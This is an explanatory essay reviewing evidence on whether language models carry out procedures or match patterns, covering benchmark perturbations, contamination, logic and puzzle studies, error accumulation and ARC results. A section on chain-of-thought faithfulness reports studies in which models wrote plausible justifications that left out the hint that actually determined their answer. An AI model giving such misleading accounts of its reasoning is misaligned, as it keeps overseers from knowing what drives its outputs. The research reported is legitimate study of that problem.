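The versions also differ in the order they mention the siblings, however. The one GPT-4 got right mentions the brothers first, and the one it got wrong mentions the sisters first. Neither change should matter, so this is still a failure, but we can't tell which change caused it. Nezhurina and colleagues accept that models sometimes reach the right answer by correct reasoning, but they argue that this reasoning is fragile. If so, a model's score on one version of a problem is a poor guide to its score on another.

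### Changes that break the old method

All of these tests look for failures when the correct method stays the same. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) also tests whether a model adapts when the method has to change. According to *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), MATH-Perturb alters each of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, in two ways. A simple change keeps the original method valid, while a hard change looks almost as small but makes that method fail.

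For example, suppose a problem asks for the smallest value of *x* + 9/*x* when *x* is positive. A standard method gives 2 × √9, or 6, when *x* is 3. Replacing 9 with 16 is a simple change, and the same method gives 8. Requiring *x* to be at least 5 in the original problem is a hard change, because *x* can no longer be 3. The smallest value is then 5 + 9/5, or 6.8.

A model that has learned only to apply the standard method will pass the simple version and fail the hard one, so most tests with new numbers would miss this kind of shortcut. But hard changes often also make a problem more difficult, so a lower score does not by itself show that a model used the standard method. The wrong answers are more informative. A model that answers 6 has probably ignored the new condition, while one that answers 7.2 may have used the right method but made an arithmetic error.

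### Questions that models have already seen

Researchers can find out how much contamination raises scores by writing a new test. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), by Hugh Zhang and colleagues, presents such a test for GSM8K, called GSM1k. The researchers had people write new problems in the same style, matched them to the originals for difficulty and kept them private.

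Some model families, including Phi and Mistral, did consistently worse on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger gaps between the two scores, as we would expect if they had seen it in training. This is better evidence of contamination than the drops in GSM-Symbolic, because the researchers checked that people found the two tests about equally hard. The results also show that contamination does not account for every high score, since the best models could solve unpublished problems even though they may well have seen GSM8K too.

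Faulty grading can make a test misleading, as can contamination. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faults in real software and automatic checks decide whether each repair works. OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. As The Decoder reported, it also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks, which reject some correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test.

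Contamination inflates a model's score and faulty checks lower it, but the two errors do not simply cancel out. A correct repair passes a faulty check only if it happens to match what the check requires. A model that has seen the original repair is more likely to produce a match, so faulty checks may reward contamination.

### What newer models do

The strongest models' scores now drop little when a question's names and numbers change. GPT-4o had almost no drop in 2024, and o1-preview handled the longer questions nearly as well as the original ones. Irrelevant clauses still mislead newer models when they seem as if they might matter. When a clause clearly doesn't matter, the March 2026 results suggest the problem is now very small, though those results come from a forum post and cover only 117 questions.

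The evidence on Alice's family is older and less encouraging. Nezhurina and colleagues found that the scores of early reasoning models, including o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, still varied widely between related versions of the problem. Models from 2026 may do better, but it seems nobody has published a test of them on the full set of versions. The same is true of addition in base 9, the altered chess openings and the shuffled alphabets. McCoy and colleagues' results for o1 suggest that training for reasoning narrows the gap between scores on common and rare tasks, so GPT-4's scores from 2023 are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

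Repeating the old questions would not be enough, because the base 9 study has been public since 2023 and a developer can easily generate millions of sums in any base for reinforcement learning. A high score might mean only that base 9 had become a familiar task. A new test could instead use a rule that nobody is likely to have trained on, such as ordinary arithmetic in which the symbols 3 and 7 trade values, so that 3 + 1 = 8. People should take the same test, with as much time as they need.

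## Whether models carry out procedures or match patterns

Researchers test whether language models are closer to carrying out procedures or matching patterns by using tasks with a known correct procedure, and making them longer or generating them in different ways. For example, someone who knows long multiplication can use the same steps on numbers of any length, given enough time, while someone who has only memorised many products can answer those and perhaps guess at similar ones.

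### A procedure that BERT could hold but did not learn

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, tested whether BERT could learn a very simple kind of logic. Their problems, called SimpleLogic, list some facts about Alice and some rules, and ask whether a further statement follows. Suppose the facts are that Alice is happy and that she is kind, and the rules are:

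- If Alice is happy and kind, she is calm.
- If Alice is calm, she is brave.
- If Alice is brave and tall, she is proud.

To find out whether Alice is brave, we go through the rules repeatedly and add whatever they prove. The first pass adds "calm" and the second adds "brave", so the answer is yes. Nothing proves that Alice is tall, so no pass adds "proud", and the answer for "proud" is no. This procedure is called forward chaining, and the number of passes a problem needs is its depth. SimpleLogic problems have a depth of up to six and use 5 to 30 adjectives. The ordinary meanings of the adjectives make no difference.

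Zhang and colleagues set BERT's weights by hand to prove that the model can carry out this procedure. In their version, the first layer reads the problem and almost every later layer makes one pass through the rules. With the standard 12 layers, it solved every problem up to a depth of 10.

They then trained an ordinary BERT on examples they generated in two ways. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random and works out what follows. The "answers first" method randomly chooses which adjectives are true of Alice, then picks facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but each produces some kinds more often than others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

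| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |

Forward chaining works on every problem, however it was generated. BERT's scores depended heavily on how the problems were generated, so it must have learned something other than forward chaining. Training on problems from both methods did not help much. BERT then scored 95.6% on the deepest problems in the mixture, but 55.2% when the "answers first" method was changed slightly. Random guessing would score 50%.

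One clue BERT had learned was the number of rules. Adding a rule can allow new proofs but can't undo existing ones, so a statement is more likely to follow when there are more rules. In a small case with four adjectives, "happy", "kind", "calm" and "brave", suppose the only fact is that Alice is happy, the question is whether she is brave, and every rule has a single condition, such as "if happy, then calm". There are 12 possible rules. If we pick one at random, the chance that the answer is yes is 8%, because only "if happy, then brave" would prove it. The chance of a yes rises to 20% with two rules, 34% with three and 99% with nine, and with ten or more the answer is always yes. Someone could do well on such problems just by counting the rules. In the "rules first" data, the answer was yes for about half of the problems with 38 rules and for 93% of those with 80.

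Unlike the clues in SNLI, which came from the habits of the people who wrote the sentences, this one comes from logic, so more careful writing would not remove it. Zhang and colleagues removed it by discarding problems until half the answers were yes for each number of rules up to 80. To keep the dataset the same size, they had to generate ten times as many problems. BERT's score on the deepest "answers first" problems then rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. This confirms that the clue had hurt BERT's performance, but the score is still poor for a task with a simple, exact solution.

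Other clues remained, such as the number of facts and the average length of the rules (a rule with more conditions is harder to satisfy). Combinations of clues predict the answer even better. In the "rules first" data, the answer was yes for 90.8% of the problems with 15 facts, 97.5% of those whose rules also had a particular average length, and 99.1% of those that had 58 rules as well. To balance a group in which 97.5% of the answers are yes, we can keep the 2.5% that are no and an equal number that are yes. That is 5% of the group, so we would have to generate 20 times as many problems, or about 56 times as many for the group with all three clues. A network can also use clues that nobody has thought of, and we can't balance the data for those.

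Zhang and colleagues think their conclusion extends to other neural networks, but they trained only BERT, which had to answer immediately and learned only from yes-or-no labels. A model that writes out its working could write down "calm" before evaluating "brave". Their experiment is most useful as a warning that a network can score almost perfectly on new examples without learning the right procedure, even if it could represent that procedure and trained on hundreds of thousands of examples of it.

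### Multiplication from familiar pieces

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studied tasks that require many steps, including multiplication. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers only 59% of the time. To find out whether training on multiplication would help, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million problems. It was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had been trained on, but failed on larger ones. It still failed on larger ones when the training examples showed every step of the working, and when training continued long after it had mastered the sizes in the training data.

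Dziri and colleagues suggest that such models match pieces of a calculation to pieces they have seen. To work out 7 × 49, for example, we calculate 7 × 9 = 63, write 3 and carry 6, then calculate 7 × 4 = 28 and add the 6 to get 34, which gives 343. Each of these results is a piece that could also occur in another problem. The researchers counted how often the pieces of each test problem had appeared in training, and found that the pieces of problems the model got right had appeared more often.

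This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because some pieces, such as those that involve zeros, may be both common and easy. People also rely on familiar pieces. A child who multiplies 7 by 49 remembers that 7 × 9 is 63. Her method still counts as a procedure because she can extend it to numbers with any number of digits. GPT-3's failure on larger numbers is better evidence, because it suggests that the model had the pieces but no general way to combine them.

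When the model multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number correctly, its written steps still contained at least one mistake 82.3% of the time. Dziri and colleagues think it had probably memorised some of the products. Whether or not it had, its answers often did not come from the steps it wrote.

### The Apple puzzles

GPT-3 and BERT are older models that were not trained with the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that get harder as pieces are added. Most of the team worked at Apple, and several had also worked on GSM-Symbolic.

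| Puzzle | Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. | *n* disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. |
| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space. | *n* of each colour need at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. |
| River Crossing | Take actors and their agents across a river. No actor may be with another agent unless their own is there. | It depends on the number of pairs and the size of the boat. |
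| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern. | It grows with the number of blocks. |

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying network. On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better and wrote less. On medium ones, long reasoning helped. On large ones, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. As puzzles approached the size at which this happened, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limits.

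Shojaee and colleagues then put the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. Accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. They found the same for Checker Jumping, a puzzle with a solution that models are less likely to have memorised.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but it usually went wrong after about four moves in River Crossing. It failed even with three pairs of people, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing solutions are rarer on the web. If so, this would be better evidence of pattern matching than the collapse, because the model failed on the shorter puzzle. However, the Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for every move, while River Crossing requires a search among several possible moves, so either familiarity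 or the need to search could explain the difference.

### Impossible crossings and output limits

Some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution, as Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply whose writing is credited mostly to the chatbot Claude Opus. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not getting them across. They have since corrected the error by restricting the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. But most of the models had already failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved.

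Lawsen also argues that models fail at the Tower of Hanoi because the answer is too long to write. Each move takes about ten tokens, so eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, 12 need about 41,000 and 13 need about 82,000. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, so the limit matters only for 13 disks or more, but most models' accuracy collapsed before nine. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models choose to stop early. One, for example, wrote that it was stopping because the list was getting too long.

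Some models may well stop before they finish a long list of moves, but that doesn't explain illegal moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that in the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. If a model had only stopped early, the moves it had already written would still be correct.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they kept each answer short by asking for only a few moves at a time, starting from the position the model had reached. The model still failed with about eight disks or more. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble even with four disks, and often made legal moves back and forth without making progress.

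Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on River Crossing puzzles that have a solution. It succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle takes 197 crossings, but it can be solved by repeatedly sending two pairs across and having one pair bring the boat back, which never separates an actor from their agent. With five pairs and three seats, hardly any sequences work, and the model has to find one. The number of moves is therefore a poor predictor of how difficult a model will find a puzzle.

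*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses nine adjustable puzzles, reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi still collapses sharply as the number of disks grows.

### How small errors add up

A model's accuracy can fall sharply even if it is still reasoning. To move ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, we move the top nine to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the nine on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so ten disks need 1,023. If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance of *n* correct moves in a row is *p*ⁿ.

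| Disks | Moves | Chance of no errors at 99% per move | Chance of no errors at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

A model that follows the right procedure but makes one mistake in a hundred moves would thus seem to lose the ability to solve the puzzle between five and ten disks. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports a real case in which small networks trained on the puzzle predicted at least 99.75% of tokens correctly with 12 disks, but the share of fully correct solutions varied between training runs.

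However, this formula is too simple for the Apple results. A first error at around move 40 suggests an accuracy of about 97.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle only 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it, so its errors must become more frequent in larger puzzles.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) identifies one reason why models make errors more often as a task goes on. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word after another and asked for the running total. The models had all the information and did not have to plan anything, so they could fail only in carrying out the steps. Nearly all of them got the first step right, but without written reasoning even the best model in the main experiment got fewer than half of its runs right after 15 steps. The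 researchers then changed the record of a model's earlier answers. The more mistakes they put in, the more mistakes the model made next, and larger models were no better. This may be because models learn to continue text, and so continue a text full of errors with another error.

Reasoning models did not have this problem, and they could take many more steps at once. The researchers measured the longest list of words that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large models that had to answer without writing out their working managed six at most. Adding numbers is easier to divide into parts than the Tower of Hanoi, so these lengths do not carry over to other tasks. But differences this large between models of the same year make a fixed limit on neural networks an unlikely explanation.

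Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose another reason. At each step of a long task a model should attend to a few tokens and ignore the rest, but it always attends a little to the wrong ones. These small disturbances grow with the length of the task, and the model writes a wrong token when they pass a threshold. In the simplest version of their formula, the accuracy on a task of length *c* is

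1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)),

where *r* measures the disturbance. Suppose *r* is 1/40,000. The accuracy is then 98% for 100 steps, 63% for 200 and 22% for 400. If errors were independent and the accuracy for 100 steps were also 98%, it would still be 96% for 200 steps and 93% for 400. So the formula predicts a long stretch of success followed by a steep fall, with no change in the model's method.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks with three reasoning models and about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they supplied a rule that gives the disk for each move directly. For move 12, which is 1100 in binary, the last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. This rule removes the need to plan, yet accuracy still collapsed on long runs, and the formula fitted the fall well.

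A good fit does not prove that the explanation is right, since other causes could produce a similar curve. But the researchers also used their idea to reduce errors. When they labelled each digit in a multiplication with its place, Gemini 2.5 Flash became more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was without the labels. (Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes both models.)

The formula failed completely on one task, ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It worked again when the researchers made the model follow a fixed method digit by digit. They suspect that the model otherwise uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, it has several procedures for addition, and perhaps no good way of choosing between them.

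### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

A reasoning model's chain of thought often looks like a procedure, with each step following from the one before. In 2025 Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues tested how well such reasoning works on problems that differ from the training data. They trained small language models from scratch to transform strings of letters, either by replacing each letter with the one 13 places later, wrapping around the alphabet, or by rotating the string by one position. The models wrote out each step and were almost perfect on the combinations of operations and string lengths used in training. They mostly failed on new combinations and on slightly longer or shorter strings, although their steps often still looked sensible.

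Some right answers came from wrong steps, which can happen because the two operations give the same result in either order. Applying the cipher to ABCD gives NOPQ, and moving the first letter to the end then gives OPQN. Moving the first letter before applying the cipher gives BCDA and then OPQN. A model that had learned the operations in one order could therefore answer a question about the other order correctly while writing steps that did not match the question.

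Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "mirage" that vanishes outside the training distribution. Their experiment supports this for the models they trained, which were tiny and trained only on the experiment's strings. A commercial model is trained on thousands of kinds of problem, and much of what it learns may be how to combine old steps in new ways. A small amount of further training on the new kinds of problem also fixed much of the tiny models' failure, which suggests that they were missing relatively little.

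A chain of thought can also leave out what decided the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude multiple-choice questions, after several solved examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong. In another test, without solved examples, the user suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers, and of the 426 that the researchers read, only one mentioned what had influenced the model.

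Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did a similar experiment with reasoning models in 2025. They added a hint to each question, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

These results show that we cannot learn a model's reasons just by reading its chain of thought, but they don't show that the text plays no part in reaching the answer. A model can choose between (A) and (B) without writing anything, so the text can justify a choice that the hint has already determined. But the models in Sinha and colleagues' test could add only a handful of numbers without written working and hundreds with it, so the text must have been part of the calculation for the longer lists. A chain of thought is probably most trustworthy when the model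 needs it to find the answer.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

If reasoning models follow procedures better than older ones, they may have learned the procedures in reinforcement learning, or they may have had them already and learned to use them more often. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training by giving them many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

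1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models, given many attempts, caught up and often overtook them. They concluded that the training mostly makes a model choose good solutions it could already find, and that the model may lose some of the rarer ones.

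Many attempts also give more chances to be right by luck. The answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Puzzles are a better test because nobody could guess a long list of moves that way. Shojaee and colleagues found that models with and without long reasoning did about equally well on an older set of mathematics problems when both could write the same total amount, but the reasoning models still did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. This comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning either, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the same trained model with long reasoning switched on or off.

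Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia disputed Yue and colleagues' conclusion in 2025. They reported that a small model learned through reinforcement learning to solve some problems its base model never solved, however many attempts the base model had. They trained the model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The effect of reinforcement learning may therefore depend on the amount of training and on how far the tasks are from what the model has already mastered.

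The line between selecting an ability and creating one is also less clear than the dispute suggests. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model will succeed 36% of the time. In practice the base model could not solve the problem and the trained model often can, although one could say that training only selected steps the base model could already take. Similarly, someone who learns to play a sonata has acquired a new ability, even if she could already play every note in it.

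If Yue and colleagues are right about most cases, the base models picked up the procedures largely by predicting what people write, which counts in favour of learning from text.

### What failure at length shows

People can know a procedure and still fail at long tasks. Few people who know how to multiply can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads. We think someone knows the procedure if they can explain it, get short cases right whatever the digits are, and find and correct their mistakes. Failure on a long case and success on short ones are therefore both weak evidence about whether a model has a procedure.

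The comparison with mental arithmetic is fair to BERT and to any model that has to answer at once. It is less fair to a reasoning model, which can write tens of thousands of tokens and reread them, much as a person uses paper. Many people would probably make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves even on paper, but Shojaee and colleagues did not test people, so we do not know how often this would happen. A careful person would at least notice an illegal move and go back.

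The kind of failure is better evidence than the length at which it occurs. Someone who follows a procedure but sometimes slips should do equally well on familiar and unfamiliar versions of a task if both take the same number of equally easy steps. BERT failed this test on SimpleLogic, where it did much worse on problems of the same depth when the researchers generated them differently. The reasoning models' errors on the Tower of Hanoi are compatible with carrying out a procedure unreliably, especially since their accuracy still fell when the researchers gave them the rule.

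Unreliable execution is still a defect. Shojaee and colleagues ask how we can expect a model to coordinate complicated software if it cannot follow a short list of instructions for long. An engineer who needs every step to be right has the same problem whether the model knew the method and made a mistake or never knew the method.

Running code removes most of this problem. Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports that they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. The program needs only a few lines because it repeats the instruction to move the smaller stack, then the largest disk, then the smaller stack again. The computer carries out each step without error, so adding disks hardly affects accuracy.

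Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are common on the web, so a model may only have to remember one. They compare writing a program to using software in an integration exam meant to test whether the student understands the method. The objection is right about the Tower of Hanoi. But if a puzzle has new rules and no published program, a model has to work out a general method from the rules before it can write one. In that case, a working program is better evidence of a procedure than a long list of correct moves, because it has to cover sizes that the model has never tried.

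Code helps only where someone can state the steps exactly. Sinha and colleagues note that much reasoning is too vague to turn into a program, and that a model using many tools in succession still has to call the right one each time. For example, a lawyer comparing 50 witness statements has no program that decides which ones contradict each other. A model doing this work has to carry out the steps itself, and its small errors can still add up.

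## Whether success on new problems shows understanding

A model that writes a program for the Tower of Hanoi may only be remembering one from the web. Researchers therefore also test models on new puzzles and on open questions in mathematics, because a model cannot remember the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. But a problem can be new without requiring a new idea, like the next exercise for a student who has already done 500 on quadratic equations. A problem with no published answer may also resemble thousands of problems in a model's training data, so we have to ask how much of the solution the model could have taken from them.

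### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, explains that Chollet separates intelligence, a process, from skill, its result. His definition accounts for what a system knew at the start, how much practice it had, the range of tasks it can learn, and how much the new tasks differ from the ones it practised.

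Suppose two people play a new card game equally well after ten hands, but one has played similar games for years and the other has never held a card. By Chollet's definition, the beginner has shown more intelligence, because they reached the same skill with less experience. Chen and colleagues, who argue that models already have general intelligence, think it makes no difference how long a chess master took to learn. The commentary doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence is just efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it.

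Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to measure how well a solver handles new problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one simple puzzle of this kind, the first grid contains several coloured shapes at different heights, and the second is the same but without the top and bottom shapes. The puzzles depend only on basic ideas such as objects, number and position, so knowing a lot of facts should not help.

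*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. This is a fair reason not to treat a high score as proof of general intelligence, but it matters less if we only want to know whether a model can find a rule it hasn't been told.

### Rising scores on ARC

In the 2024 competition on the original ARC, the best program solved about 54% of the puzzles. A preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored up to 88% on a similar set. Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and reported in May that o3 had scored 3.0% on it. Fourteen months later, the ARC Prize Foundation reported a score of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

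The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the pairs of grids with small games that have no instructions. The player has to try actions, work out what they do and what the goal is, and plan how to reach it. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation changed the format partly because models can overfit to even carefully built sets of fixed puzzles once developers create training data aimed at them. The score also depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. Ordinary people can solve every game, but when the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%.

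In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores came from different harnesses, the software that passes information between a model and a test. With the standard harness, the model has to choose what to write in its notes, which it can carry forward through the game. The other harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, and it also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to make room for more. The table shows Astra's scores at several reasoning settings.

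| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The games and the model were the same, so most of the points Astra lost with the standard harness probably reflect lost information, not an inability to work out the rules. The taxi network that had a good map but lost track of its position failed in a similar way. OpenAI had made this argument about an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model got past the first level with the standard harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

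Comparing models, however, requires scores from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still a very large increase.

One of Astra's notes reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, that the player is carrying nothing, and the direction the player is facing. This looks like a world model written out in text. One could test whether Astra relies on it by changing "west" to "east" in the notes and seeing whether its next moves change to match.

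With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. But the number of actions measures only how much experience of a game a player needed, not what the model learned before the test. If Astra had trained on thousands of similar games, it might have been less efficient by Chollet's definition than a person who took twice as many actions. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

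### Right answers with unintended rules

A solver can give the right grid without finding the rule the designer intended. Beger, Yi and colleagues therefore asked models to state their rules as well (*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, 2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles in the ARC format, each built around a concept such as "inside and outside". They judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

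The models usually received each grid as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour. The digits were chosen arbitrarily, but the models sometimes used their values in a rule. In the puzzle about the top and bottom shapes, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the digit for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

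In another puzzle, where digits represent colours, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed choosing the second smallest of the least frequent digits, or the only one if there was just one. For the row 2 5 8, both rules give 5. For 8 2 5, the middle digit is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5. Claude got the test grid right because its rule happened to give the same answer as the intended one there.

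The table gives the results when models could run Python code. People saw the puzzles only as images.

| Solver | Right grids, from text | Right grids, from images | Intended rules, from images | Right answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% | about 27% (text) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% | about 27% (text) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% | about 19% (text) |
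| People | – | 73% | – | about 7% (images) |

o3 matched people on accuracy when it worked from text, but over a quarter of its right answers came with a rule that was not the intended one. With images, the scores were misleading in the opposite direction. All three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, partly because they had trouble seeing how large the grid was. A low score on images therefore understated how well the models had grasped the rules.

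A model may not have used the rule it stated, but in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, its grid matched that rule. This is better evidence of the model's method than Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added two numbers. Haiku said it carried the one, which gives the same sum as the method it really used, so the sum couldn't confirm its account. A grid can help confirm a stated rule because an odd rule about colour numbers often gives a different grid from the intended rule.

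The comparison with people is less certain. About 19% of the rules that people gave for right answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those had been unintended, the figure for people would rise from 7% to 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be smaller than it looks. People might also have noticed patterns in the digits if they had been shown them. Beger and colleagues accept this but say they are challenging the assumption that a high score on the digit version shows humanlike abstraction. They are right to challenge it, whatever people would do with digits.

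These models date from 2025. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models with downloadable weights on 1,600 new puzzles about the same concepts, each with ten test grids. The best model got 63.5% of the grids right, but no model got all ten right on more than 24% of the puzzles. The best model would have got all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles if it had had an independent 63.5% chance on each grid, and on about 63% if it had always got either all ten right or none. Its actual result was between these, so on many puzzles the model either had a rule that worked on only some of the grids or made mistakes in applying a good one.

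Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity was similar for puzzles that needed the same operation, such as recolouring or moving a shape, even when the puzzles looked very different. The activity was much less similar for puzzles that shared a concept such as "inside and outside". The models had evidently formed some abstractions, though not mainly the ones the designers used to organise the puzzles. As with a probe, this pattern does not show that a model uses the abstraction to find its answer.

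### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics offers harder problems and stricter checks. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems with unpublished answers. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98%, and in September 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated. But the test checks only the final answer, which a model can sometimes reach by a lucky guess or an incomplete argument.

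Mathematicians can write formal proofs in a programming language called Lean, and a computer then checks every step. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used Lean to test models on 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones that seemed most interesting and difficult. A model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no human help.

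GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five. These further attempts don't allow a fair comparison between models, and they brought the total cost to over $220,000, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

One of the five was a question Erdős first asked in 1931, at the age of 18. It is about sets of *n* whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, and how small the largest number, *N*, can be compared with 2ⁿ. The sets 1, 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 6, 7 both have this property, and *N*/2ⁿ is 0.5 for the first and about 0.44 for the second. The best earlier method brought this ratio down to about 0.22. Erdős thought it could not go below some fixed limit above zero, but Astra proved that it can get as close to zero as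 we like.

Astra could not have copied this proof, because none existed, but it could have combined known ideas in a new way. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may need only a small change to an existing method, and experts often need a long time to tell whether a proof contains an important new idea. Repeated attempts provide a little more evidence. Astra disproved one conjecture six times, and after a first look Bloom and Adamczewski thought those disproofs contained three distinct arguments, which would be unlikely if the model were reciting one half-remembered proof.

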